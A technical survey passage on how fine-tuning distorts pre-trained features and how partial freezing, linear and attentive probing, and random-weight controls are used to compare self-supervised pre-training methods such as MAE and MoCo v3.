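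As predicted, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. The exception was full fine-tuning on the satellite images. But the OOD features in Living-17 moved 89% as far as the ID features, whereas in the linear model, features in unseen directions do not move at all. It is hard to tell whether such a small difference accounts for the loss of OOD accuracy.

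Drift falls much more under LP-FT, by a factor of about seventeen on ID images. Some of this drop may come from the learning rate, since Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT tends to work best with a lower one, and smaller steps reduce drift regardless of which head is used.

### Small shifts and weaker features

Full fine-tuning did better than probing on the two OOD sets whose makers tried to reproduce the original data. On CIFAR-10.1, a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and probing scored 82.7%. On ImageNetV2, the scores were 71.5% and 69.7%. These test images closely resemble the training data, so full fine-tuning's better fit to that data carries over.

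The quality of the pre-trained features matters too. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with MoCo-v1, an older contrastive model with 10% worse ImageNet accuracy than the MoCo-v2 model they had used before.

| Pre-trained model | OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) | OOD accuracy, linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| MoCo-v1 | 71 | 66 |

This makes the comparison between the two scores ambiguous as a measure of pre-training. When full fine-tuning scores higher on OOD data, it may have preserved the features well, or the features may have been too weak to be worth preserving. For the same reason, full fine-tuning can narrow the gap between a better and a worse pre-training method. These two models differ by 16 points under probing and by 7 under full fine-tuning.

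### Cases where OOD features move more

Later experiments contradicted the prediction that ID features move further. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on ImageNet and on the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Features moved about as far for ID images as for OOD images after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and further for OOD images after fine-tuning on DomainNet.

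They also compared different starting heads. CLIP can build a head without training it, because its text model converts each category name into a list of weights. The table shows the average OOD accuracy of the mid-sized model, ViT-B/16, over four test sets for each task.

| Model | DomainNet (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training, head from category names | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 47.5 | 54.4 |
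| Full fine-tuning, head starts at zero | 53.0 | 55.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts from category names | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | 46.0 | 53.3 |

LP-FT reduced the drift but had the lowest OOD accuracy of all, so low drift was not enough to make these models robust. Linear probing also did badly, although it causes no drift. A likely reason is that a head trained only on photographs can rely on features that work for photographs but fail for other styles. The linear theory largely rules this out, because it assumes that good features let the training data determine a good head.

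The ImageNet results of Nam and colleagues also conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who used the same CLIP model and four test sets. Kumar and colleagues found an average accuracy of 58% for probing and 48% for full fine-tuning, while Nam and colleagues found that full fine-tuning from a zero head was about a point ahead of probing. The two teams used different training settings, including learning rates, so the settings must account for much of the damage that the earlier study measured.

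In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a network pre-trained to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, then fine-tuned it to predict eight properties of small molecules. The out-of-distribution test molecules had unusually high or low values of the property being predicted. Compared with training from scratch, full fine-tuning improved accuracy by 17.8% on in-distribution molecules but only 5.6% on out-of-distribution ones.

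For one property, an electron energy level called LUMO, they measured a feature drift of 3.75 on ID test data and 6.54 on OOD data. They used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which treats the features of all molecules as a cloud of points and measures the smallest average distance the points must move to turn the old cloud into the new one. It does not track individual molecules, so if the only change is that two molecules swap places, the distance is zero even though both have moved. The average movement per molecule, which Kumar and colleagues measured, can therefore be larger than these figures but not smaller. The results strongly suggest, but do not prove, that OOD features moved more.

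The linear model allows OOD features to move more than ID features. In this model, features stay fixed in directions perpendicular to the training data, but not every OOD input lies in such a direction. In the worked example, fine-tuning moves the feature of the training input (1, 0) by 0.425. It moves the feature of (3, 0) three times as far, because that input points in the same direction and is three times as long. Molecules with extreme property values may be OOD in a similar way. These results rule out using "ID features move more" as a general test for distortion. Fine-tuning can cause harm whenever it moves the features of different inputs by different amounts, regardless of which group moves more.

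### Training on the old task at the same time

Zhang and colleagues propose multi-task fine-tuning as a remedy. The backbone gets two heads, a new one for the molecular property and one for the original task of predicting energies and forces. Training minimises both losses together, which limits how much the features needed for the original task can change.

| Method | ID gain over training from scratch | OOD gain over training from scratch | ID drift | OOD drift |
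|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | −37% | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 17.8% | 5.6% | 3.75 | 6.54 |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% | 17.1% | 1.49 | 1.97 |

The gains are averages over the eight properties, while the drift figures are for LUMO. Some drift was necessary here, since probing lost a lot of ID accuracy, presumably because features for energies and forces are not enough to predict the new properties.

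A good part of the OOD benefit of multi-task training comes from seeing the energy and force data during fine-tuning, rather than from protecting the pre-trained features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights on both tasks, so it had no pre-trained features to protect. On three electronic properties, its OOD error was about 11% higher than that of the pre-trained network with multi-task training, but still lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

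The second task also has to suit the first. Results were best when the second task used energies and forces for small organic molecules. When the researchers substituted data on inorganic materials, catalysts or metal–organic frameworks, OOD error rose by 18% to 22%. Two of these three substitutes gave higher error than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Language models and the starting head

In the linear theory, full fine-tuning distorts features because the head is bad at the start. The theory applies fairly directly to a language model fine-tuned to classify text, which usually gets a new random head. A model fine-tuned to write answers normally keeps its pre-trained output layer, so this cause of distortion may be absent.

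Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied new heads on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 13 text classification datasets. They used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training as a small step from the starting weights. In this approximation, the features of an input x change by

learning rate × sum over training examples i of K(x, xᵢ) · V₀ᵀδᵢ

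where V₀ is the starting head, δᵢ is the error on example i, and K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a weight update for example i affects the features of x. In a linear backbone, K is zero when x and xᵢ are perpendicular, which gives back the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a deep network K will rarely be exactly zero, so training can move the features of inputs quite unlike the training data. This may be why OOD features drift so much in practice.

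Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why LP-FT reduces drift. Probing makes the head more accurate, which shrinks the errors δᵢ, and it also makes the head much larger. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm (its overall size) rose from 0.78 to 31. With a larger head, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output. When they artificially enlarged the starting head, the features moved less in almost every case.

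A large head also makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the outputs by a suitable constant, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

For models that keep their output layer, the theory predicts less distortion but still some, because the gradient for B contains the error e, and a new answer format or a new fact produces errors even with a good head. Two results support this. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues described in the previous section, a language model that learned invented facts drifted and forgot real ones, although it needed no new head to answer questions in words. The CLIP models of Nam and colleagues lost 2 to 4 points of OOD accuracy even when they started from the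 head built from category names. That head did better than one that started at zero, so the choice of head matters, but damage can occur without a random head. A cleaner test would fine-tune one language model twice on the same data, once with its own output layer and once with a random one, and compare the drift on unrelated texts.

### Tasks that need a new feature

The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pre-trained features, where probing alone already gives the right answer. Kumar and colleagues present it as a first result and could not extend it to imperfect features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) examines a case with incomplete features. Its network has one hidden layer and uses ReLU, a simple nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. The task depends on m + 1 features.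 Pre-training has supplied m of them, and the network has one spare unit that can learn the last.

LP-FT only postpones the distortion in this setting. During probing, the head gives the m known features the wrong weights because they compensate for the missing one. Once the backbone is trained too, the head has to correct these weights, and the known features change as it does.

Boursier and Flammarion analyse two-timescale fine-tuning, in which the head learns much faster than the backbone. In the limit, the head is always optimal for the current features, so it no longer distorts the backbone. They prove that the network then learns the missing feature and keeps the others, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to one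 another and that d is large compared with m².

They also ran a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. To measure distortion, they trained a new head for the old task on the fine-tuned features and recorded its error, so that harmless rotations of the features would not count as distortion. LP-FT did well at first, but its distortion grew during training until it roughly matched that of full fine-tuning. Two-timescale training caused almost none, but took many more passes through the data. All methods except probing fitted the training data almost perfectly, so training loss would not have shown the difference.

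The ranking was different on real images. When Kumar and colleagues set the head's learning rate to ten times the backbone's on Living-17, OOD accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for LP-FT. A factor of ten is far from the limit in the proof, and this task may not need new features, since probing alone reached 82.2%. The simulation suggests that LP-FT is safest when a probe already does well and training stops early.

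The scale of a new head can also decide whether pre-training has any influence on the result. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived this for diagonal linear networks. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training prefers those that use "cheap" inputs, and input number i is cheaper the larger the value of

kᵢ = ( 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (βᵢ/c)²)) + γ² )²

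Here βᵢ is the weight that pre-training gave to this input, c is the overall scale of the weights before pre-training, λ describes how that scale divides between the two layers, and γ is the scale of the new head. Inputs that mattered in pre-training have a large βᵢ, so the penalty for using them again is smaller. But if the new head's scale γ is very large, the last term is much larger than the others and all inputs are penalized equally. Fine-tuning then reaches the same solution whatever the network learned in pre-training. Anguita and colleagues found that these scales also affected accuracy on new data in image networks and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

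## Comparing pre-training methods with part of the network frozen

Full fine-tuning can change two backbones so much that their scores barely reflect a real difference between their pre-training methods. Linear probing leaves the backbones unchanged, but its scores miss features that a weighted sum cannot use. Partial fine-tuning covers the range between these two methods by tuning the last k blocks of each network for several values of k, which gives each pre-training method a curve instead of a single score.

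### How to run the comparison

1. Match the networks. Both methods should have trained the same architecture on the same data. The amount of pre-training is harder to match, because an epoch (one pass through the data) costs more in some methods than in others. He and colleagues report that their masked autoencoder took 31 hours for 1,600 epochs, while the contrastive method MoCo v3 took 36 hours for 300 epochs on the same hardware.
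2. Choose the cut points in advance. Include k = 0 and the full network, and put most of the other points at small k, where accuracy usually changes fastest. Check for layers below the first block too. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) tunes 0, 1, 5, 9 or 12 blocks of a 12-block model for heart recordings. The convolutional layers underneath stay frozen even at 12, so full fine-tuning needs a separate run.
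3. Train the last k blocks from their pre-trained weights, with the same kind of head for both methods.
4. Search for the best training settings separately at each k and for each method, using validation data that play no part in the final test. With fewer trainable blocks, training usually has to last longer, so He and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 epochs. Linear probing needs a different recipe again, because the regularisation that helps full fine-tuning tends to harm a linear head.
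5. Repeat every point with several random seeds and, if possible, with several separately pre-trained backbones per method, since one backbone cannot stand for its method.
6. Plot accuracy against k for both methods, and add the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch as a horizontal line. The frozen part needs a control of its own, which the next section covers.

With eight cut points, two methods and nine combinations of settings, the search alone takes 144 runs. Runs with a small k take less compute because the updates stop at the first frozen block. In *On the performance of pre-trained vision transformers for supernova spectral classification* (2026), tuning the last four layers made each epoch 50–60% longer than with a frozen backbone, and tuning all layers made it 2.5 to 2.8 times as long.

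A small k keeps the result close to what pre-training produced, because the labels can change only the top of the network. *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026) therefore unfreezes only the last one or two blocks of a heart-ultrasound backbone, to test whether the frozen features already hold most of the information about the left ventricle. The drawback of a small k is that the score depends heavily on how the last few layers encode that information.

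With an intermediate k, the top of the network can recombine features non-linearly while the lower half keeps its pre-trained weights. This range is best for finding useful features that a linear head cannot extract. The labels also contribute more, so the score no longer measures the pre-trained features alone.

A large k is the right setting for choosing a backbone to fine-tune, because it is closest to how developers normally use one. But fine-tuning on the labels can then make up for much of what either network lacks, which makes it hard to tell what the two pre-training methods taught them.

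### Masked autoencoders against MoCo v3

The best-known curve of this kind comes from He and colleagues, who compared their masked autoencoder (MAE) with MoCo v3. Both models were ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 blocks, and were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. MAE hid 75% of each image during pre-training. He and colleagues then trained the last k blocks on the same photographs with labels. The paper appeared in 2022, and newer methods have overtaken both, but the comparison is still useful because the ranking of the two methods depends so clearly on k.

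The from-scratch baseline for the last two columns is 82.5%.

| Blocks tuned (k) | MAE (%) | MoCo v3 (%) | Lead of MAE (points) | MAE minus scratch | MoCo v3 minus scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5 | 77.6 | −4.1 | −9.0 | −4.9 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 79.9 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 80.8 | +2.3 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 81.6 | +2.6 | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 81.9 | +2.5 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
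| 12 | 84.6 | 83.2 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| 18 | 84.7 | 83.8 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| 24 | 84.9 | 84.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 |

MoCo v3 leads MAE by 4.1 points under linear probing, but MAE leads once a single block is tuned. MAE's lead peaks at 2.6 points with four blocks tuned and shrinks to 0.8 under full fine-tuning. Reporting results for only one number of tuned blocks could therefore make either method look better, or make the two look almost equal.

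MAE's lead shrinks between k = 4 and k = 24 because MoCo v3 gains 2.5 points and MAE gains only 0.7. A ceiling effect, in which all differences get smaller as accuracy approaches its maximum, doesn't fully explain this, because MAE's relative advantage also shrinks. It makes 14% fewer errors than MoCo v3 with four blocks tuned, but only 5% fewer with all blocks tuned. A plausible explanation is that MoCo v3's middle blocks suited the task less well, and training on the labels improved them once they were unfrozen.

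With two blocks tuned, a network pre-trained with MAE beats one trained from scratch, which scores 82.5%. A network pre-trained with MoCo v3 needs between seven and twelve tuned blocks to do so. Pre-training may still have helped a partially tuned network that scores below 82.5%, because the network trained from scratch could adjust all 24 blocks. Full fine-tuning also adjusts all 24, so the comparison is fair in this respect, and pre-training adds 2.4 points with MAE and 1.6 with MoCo v3.

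The size of these gains depends on how good the baseline is. An earlier paper reached only 76.5% with the same architecture trained from scratch, and MAE would appear to add 8.4 points to that figure. He and colleagues reached 82.5% from scratch with stronger regularisation and 200 epochs of training, compared with 50 epochs for fine-tuning.

The figures have no error bars, and each method has one pre-trained backbone. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points from the random choice of test images. The 0.8-point lead is well above this, but the variation between pre-training runs is unknown and could be larger.

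The lead at either end also depends on the version of MAE. The curve uses a model pre-trained for 800 epochs. A version pre-trained for 1,600 epochs, with a slightly different reconstruction target, reached 75.8% under linear probing and 85.9% under full fine-tuning. With that version, MAE would trail by 1.8 points at k = 0 and lead by 1.8 at k = 24.

### What each end of the curve hides

A linear probe uses only the features from the backbone's last layer, so its score depends on where in the network pre-training put the useful features. In MAE, for example, the backbone passes its features to a decoder, a second network that predicts the missing pixels and that developers discard after pre-training. If the decoder is small, the last blocks of the backbone have to help predict pixels, which makes them less useful for recognising objects.

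Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of MAE's decoder from one block to eight. Linear probing accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after full fine-tuning rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With the one-block decoder, MAE would have trailed MoCo v3 by 12 points under linear probing instead of 4, although its backbone was almost as good for full fine-tuning.

Linear probing also misses features that need a non-linear step. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each patch's features separately. Tuning only the MLP of the last block, with the other 23 and a half blocks frozen, raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%. This is three quarters of the gain from tuning the whole block, so much of the information that the linear probe failed to use was already present. The paper doesn't report the result of tuning only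 this MLP for MoCo v3, so MAE's 79.1% can't be compared directly with MoCo v3's 77.6%.

Full fine-tuning hides large differences in the quality of frozen features. When He and colleagues extended MAE's pre-training from 100 to 1,600 epochs, linear probing accuracy rose 17.8 points, from 57.3% to 75.1%, while full fine-tuning accuracy rose only 2.8 points, from 82.3% to 85.1%. After full fine-tuning, the network pre-trained for 100 epochs did no better than one trained from scratch, even though its frozen features were useful.

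Two backbones that differ only slightly after full fine-tuning on one task may differ more on another. He and colleagues fully fine-tuned both backbones to find objects in the COCO photographs, using the longer-trained MAE. MAE scored 53.3 and MoCo v3 scored 49.3, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding an object with placing a box around it. It is easy for the weaker backbone to catch up on ImageNet, because ImageNet has so many labels, and they are for the same images that both methods used in pre-training.

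### Earlier versions of the protocol

Kaiming He and colleagues cite three earlier uses of partial freezing. In the oldest, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues copied the first n layers of a trained eight-layer network, froze them, and gave all the layers above them new random weights. He and colleagues instead start those upper layers from their pre-trained weights, which changes how to read the curve. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find where in a network general features give way to features that serve only the original task.

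Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, and tested how well its lower layers worked for the other. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and layers four to seven clearly worse. Using a control described in the next section, they showed that part of this loss came from cutting the network between layers that had adapted to each other.

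When the layers above the frozen ones start from random weights, freezing fewer layers also means keeping fewer pre-trained weights. With no layers frozen, the whole network is trained from scratch, so any two pre-training methods must perform the same. In the version that He and colleagues use, the upper blocks keep their pre-trained weights, and the curve ends at full fine-tuning. A gap between methods that shrinks towards that end is informative, whereas with random upper layers the setup itself causes part of the shrinking.

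Yosinski and colleagues also trained networks in which the copied layers could change. These networks did better than ones trained only on the second half of the categories, by an average of 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. The benefit remained after 450,000 training steps on about 645,000 labelled images.

Two papers from 2016 used partial freezing to compare pre-training methods. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) pre-trained a network to work out the arrangement of nine shuffled image tiles. They compared this method with context prediction, an earlier method in which a network learns where one image patch lies relative to another. Like Yosinski and colleagues, they started the unfrozen layers from random weights. The table gives ImageNet accuracy; the same architecture trained entirely on labels reached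 57.4%.

| Frozen convolutional layers | Jigsaw (%) | Context prediction (%) | Lead of jigsaw (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 53.1 | +1.6 |
| 1–2 | 52.8 | 47.6 | +5.2 |
| 1–3 | 49.7 | 48.7 | +1.0 |
| 1–4 | 45.3 | 45.6 | −0.3 |
| 1–5 | 34.6 | 30.4 | +4.2 |

The lead varies without a pattern and disappears at the fourth layer. A difference of 0.3 points may well be noise, but a study that tested only that cut point would have missed an advantage visible at most others.

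The jigsaw network improved from 34.6% to 45.3% when Noroozi and Favaro also retrained its fifth layer. They concluded that this layer had begun to specialise in puzzles, but the improvement is weak evidence for that, because a network whose frozen layers had random weights, and so no puzzle features, improved even more, from 12.0% to 27.1%.

In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros pre-trained a network to add colour to greyscale photographs. They froze it up to a chosen point and fine-tuned the rest from the pre-trained weights, as He and colleagues later did. They then tested how well it recognised objects in the PASCAL photographs, using mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100. The table includes their results and some they collected for other methods.

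| Pre-training method | Last layer tuned | Last three layers tuned | All layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourisation | 52.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Context prediction | 44.7 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
| Tracking moving objects in video | 28.1 | 52.2 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial feature learning | 38.2 | 50.2 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | – | – | 53.3 |

Colourisation leads context prediction by 7.7 points when only the last layer is trainable, and by 0.3 when all layers are. Of the two lower-scoring methods, adversarial feature learning leads video tracking by 10.1 points when only the last layer is trainable, trails it by 2.0 when three layers are, and ties with it when all are. Full fine-tuning hides most of the differences within each pair, but pre-training still helps. Colourisation and context prediction both still beat random weights by about 12 points with all layers tuned.

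Part of the 7.7-point lead arises because context prediction had pre-trained only some of the layers, and the rest had a generic initialisation. With everything but the last layer frozen, the network had to use layers that had never been pre-trained. For a fair comparison, the architectures must match, and both methods must have pre-trained the layers that stay frozen.

### Attentive probing

Full fine-tuning of large backbones takes a lot of compute, and many recent papers on image models no longer report it. Attentive probing has become a common alternative. Like linear probing, it freezes the whole backbone, but it trains a slightly more capable head.

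A vision transformer produces a feature vector for each image patch, and often an extra one, the class token, that summarizes the image. A linear probe normally takes as input either the class token or the average of the patch vectors. This suits methods that train a summary directly, such as contrastive ones. MAE trains the patch vectors to support reconstruction, which doesn't require a good summary, so averaging them can dilute the information from the few patches that show the object.

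An attentive probe learns which patches to read. In the version proposed by *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), called efficient probing, the calculation is

aⱼ = softmax(Xᵀuⱼ)

yⱼ = WⱼXaⱼ

Each column of X is the feature vector of one patch. The probe scores each patch by multiplying its features with a learned query vector uⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights aⱼ that add up to 1. The product Xaⱼ is a weighted average of the patch features, and a learned matrix Wⱼ converts it into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe does this with several queries at once (32 by default), joins the results and passes them to a linear classifier.

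The study compared this probe with others on 15 pre-trained models. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for four of them, which all use the mid-sized ViT-B architecture and were pre-trained on ImageNet. SimMIM and MAE reconstruct masked patches, DINO matches the features of different views of an image, and iBOT combines the two approaches.

| Method | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
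|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |

The gap between the best and worst methods is 27 points under linear probing, 14 under attentive probing and just over 1 under full fine-tuning. DINO leads MAE by 9.6 points under linear probing and 2.2 under attentive probing, but trails it by 0.8 after full fine-tuning. Attentive probing therefore removes much of the reconstruction methods' disadvantage, but it does not predict which backbone will be best after full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning scores come from each method's own paper, with different training settings, so differences of a point or less between them mean little.

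*Attention, Please!* also points to rankings that change with the probe. When the probe changes, MAE overtakes BYOL, which matches views of an image, by 0.5 points, and CAPI, which predicts masked features, overtakes CLIP by 0.2 points. These cases are poor evidence about which pre-training method is better, because the margins are small and the models in each pair differ in other ways. The BYOL backbone is a much smaller convolutional network, and CLIP learned from a different dataset with captions.

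The attentive probe has more weights to train, but this explains little of its higher score. A reduced version with about 200,000 weights reached 70.3% on MAE, compared with 67.7% for a linear probe with almost four times as many. In another test, most of the improvement came from choosing which patches to read. Plain averaging of the patches gave 66.7%, choosing them with 12 queries but without the matrices Wⱼ gave 72.1%, and adding the matrices gave 75.1%.

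The type of probe also affects conclusions about where in the network the useful features are. After 6 of MAE's 12 blocks, a linear probe reached 45.8% and an attentive probe 69.6%. At the last block, they reached 67.7% and 75.6%. The upper half of the network therefore adds 22 points when measured with the linear probe, but only 6 with the attentive probe.

The attentive probe closed half of the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning with all the ImageNet labels, and three quarters of it with 5% of them. We would expect this if much of the remaining advantage of full fine-tuning comes from the labels and not from anything already in the backbone.

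Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, which compared MAE with I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden patches instead of their pixels. With the small ViT-S architecture, I-JEPA scored higher under linear probing (52.4% to 49.8%), but MAE scored higher under attentive probing (66.4% to 61.9%).

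Bootleg, the method Lowe and colleagues propose, predicts features from several layers at once. It beat MAE in the same architecture by 20.6 points with a linear probe and by 8.9 with an attentive probe. It also did best after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, but by a smaller margin. Lowe and colleagues attribute the smaller margins partly to the fine-tuning recipe, which other researchers had optimised for MAE. Searching for the best settings separately for each method is meant to avoid this bias.

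The effect also appears in Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. In *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra*, Davalas, Levantinos and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a masked autoencoder on such spectra, and an attentive probe beat a linear one on ten of eleven prediction tasks. They also compared full fine-tuning with training from scratch, and found that pre-training helped most on tasks with few labels for their difficulty. When the task was to identify 30 kinds of bacteria from noisy spectra, pre-training raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.65. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. On tasks with many labels or scores near the maximum, pre-training made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

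Researchers do not agree on how large an attentive probe should be. Some versions contain a complete transformer block. Training such a probe is close to partial fine-tuning with k = 1, except that the block starts from random weights and is added on top of the backbone. A larger probe can extract more information from the features, but the probe itself can also learn more of the task from the labels.

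*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests every backbone with the same probe, so that none scores higher because its probe is larger or better suited to it. The probe has 15.9 million weights, about 5% as many as the backbones. Using one probe rules out differences in size, but its design may still suit the way a particular backbone arranges its features. Reporting results for two kinds of probe, as *LeAVJEPA* (2026) does for a model of sound and video, at least shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of probe.

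### Freezing to save computation or gain accuracy

Developers also freeze layers for practical reasons, and their results can look just like those of a measurement, but they choose the layers differently. An investigator comparing two pre-training methods freezes the same layers in both networks and reports the results for every cut point. A developer who wants the best model can freeze whichever layers work best and ignore the other cut points.

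Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to choose which layers to train. They first fine-tune the whole network, then measure the angle between each layer's pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, with each set written as one long vector. They then go back to the pre-trained network and train only some of the layers. For a hard task they pick the layers with the largest angles, which seem to matter most for adapting. For an easy task they pick those with the smallest angles, to disturb the pre-trained network as little as possible.

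With a ViT-B backbone pre-trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet photographs, this gave 84.53% accuracy on the standard ImageNet task while training 15 million weights. Full fine-tuning gave 83.62% while training 87 million. Ye and colleagues tried five different numbers of layers, and even the worst of these runs (84.20%) beat the best of five full fine-tuning runs (83.86%). The advantage was much smaller with the Swin-B architecture, and full fine-tuning was slightly better with ConvNeXt-B.

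The method saves less computation than one would expect from the number of trained weights, because choosing the layers requires a fully fine-tuned model. The higher accuracy means that full fine-tuning, with the settings used, was not the best way to adapt this backbone, but it does not measure what pre-training contributed. A comparison between two pre-training methods would also be hard to interpret if the procedure picked different layers for each.

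On other tasks, training more of the network works better. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) adapts an image generator to several tasks, including estimating depth and outlining objects. Tuning only the last few blocks was worse on every task except image editing. Depth error was lowest when only the embeddings, the layers that convert the input into features, were frozen. For its final models, the paper trains the whole transformer, because that was best or second best on every task but editing. These results don't show that the generator's pre-trained features were poor, because the study chose which layers to train based on accuracy.

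The supernova study found that the best choice between partial and full fine-tuning can depend on the backbone, even on one task. With two ViT-B backbones, tuning the last four layers gave modest gains over a frozen network, while full fine-tuning gave much larger ones, reaching F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.88. With a Swin backbone, tuning four layers gave 0.86 and full fine-tuning gave 0.87, each with an uncertainty of 0.03. For that backbone, partial fine-tuning took about 40% less training time per epoch than full fine-tuning.

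Developers can also combine an attentive probe with small changes to the backbone. *Attention, Please!* did this for MAE with LoRA, a form of low-rank tuning. The combination reached 77.0% with 850,000 trained weights, compared with 75.6% for the probe alone with 1.4 million. It is the better choice for someone who needs a classifier with few trained weights. But LoRA changed the features in every block, so only the 75.6% measures what the frozen backbone contained.

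## Controls that a frozen-weight result needs

Freezing layers stops the labels from changing them, but the score still depends on the architecture, where the frozen part ends, and how much the trainable part can learn by itself. Any of these can make pre-training seem more or less useful than it was, and a few extra training runs can usually show whether this happened.

### Random weights in the frozen layers

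An untrained network already computes useful features. Convolution and pooling, for example, summarise local patterns even when the weights are random. Researchers measure how much of a score comes from the architecture by freezing random weights in the same layers and training the same head on the same labels.

Lemkhenter and Favaro (2020), in *Boosting Generalization in Bio-Signal Classification by Learning the Phase-Amplitude Coupling*, did this with recordings of sleeping people. Their pre-training method, PhaseSwap, breaks a signal into frequencies, each with an amplitude (strength) and a phase (timing). It combines the amplitudes of one segment with the phases of another, and the network learns to tell these hybrids from real segments. The network then classifies 30-second windows into five sleep stages. The table gives its balanced accuracy on held-out windows, which is the average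 of its accuracy on each stage.

| | Random starting weights (%) | Pre-trained weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | 70.1 | 75.2 |
| Whole network trained | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Guessing would give 20%. The frozen random network scored 50 points above that, and pre-training added another five. On recordings from other sessions, the frozen networks scored 67–68% with pre-trained weights and 62–64% with random weights.

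Lemkhenter and Favaro conclude that their pre-training task is the main reason the fully fine-tuned network beats the frozen random one by 14 points. But those two networks also differ in whether the backbone learned from the labels. In comparisons within a row of the table, which avoid this problem, pre-training contributes about five points.

The share of performance that a random network accounts for varies a lot between fields. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) covers 16 combinations of network and task for a particle detector. In all 16, a probe on a random encoder beat always guessing the most common class, and this gain was larger than the further gain from training the encoder. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), a model with a frozen random vision encoder barely learned its memory tasks, reaching 60% accuracy compared with 77% for a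 pre-trained encoder.

With the same frozen backbone, pre-trained weights can outperform random ones on one task and underperform them on another. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) measures AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On seizure recordings, the frozen brain-recording model REVE scored 0.793 with pre-trained weights and 0.691 with random ones. On another clinical task, it scored 0.570 with pre-trained weights and 0.667 with random ones.

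A badly made random control exaggerates the benefit of pre-training, and several details matter:

- **The number of draws.** Jeon and colleagues found that two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. A pre-training gain of that size means little if the study used only one random copy.
- **The distribution of the weights.** In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022), networks with frozen random filters did 2–11% better when the filters came from a distribution with a suitable covariance structure instead of a uniform one.
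- **Whether the rest of the network can train.** When Yosinski and colleagues froze three random layers, training failed to converge and accuracy stayed at chance. They note that other settings might have worked much better. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) adds normalisation to each layer and reaches 74.8% with three random layers, although on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset than ImageNet.
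- **Whether the pre-trained weights loaded.** If loading fails silently, the "pre-trained" network is just another random one. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) includes a check for this, which found that 178 of 179 weight arrays differed from a fresh initialisation.

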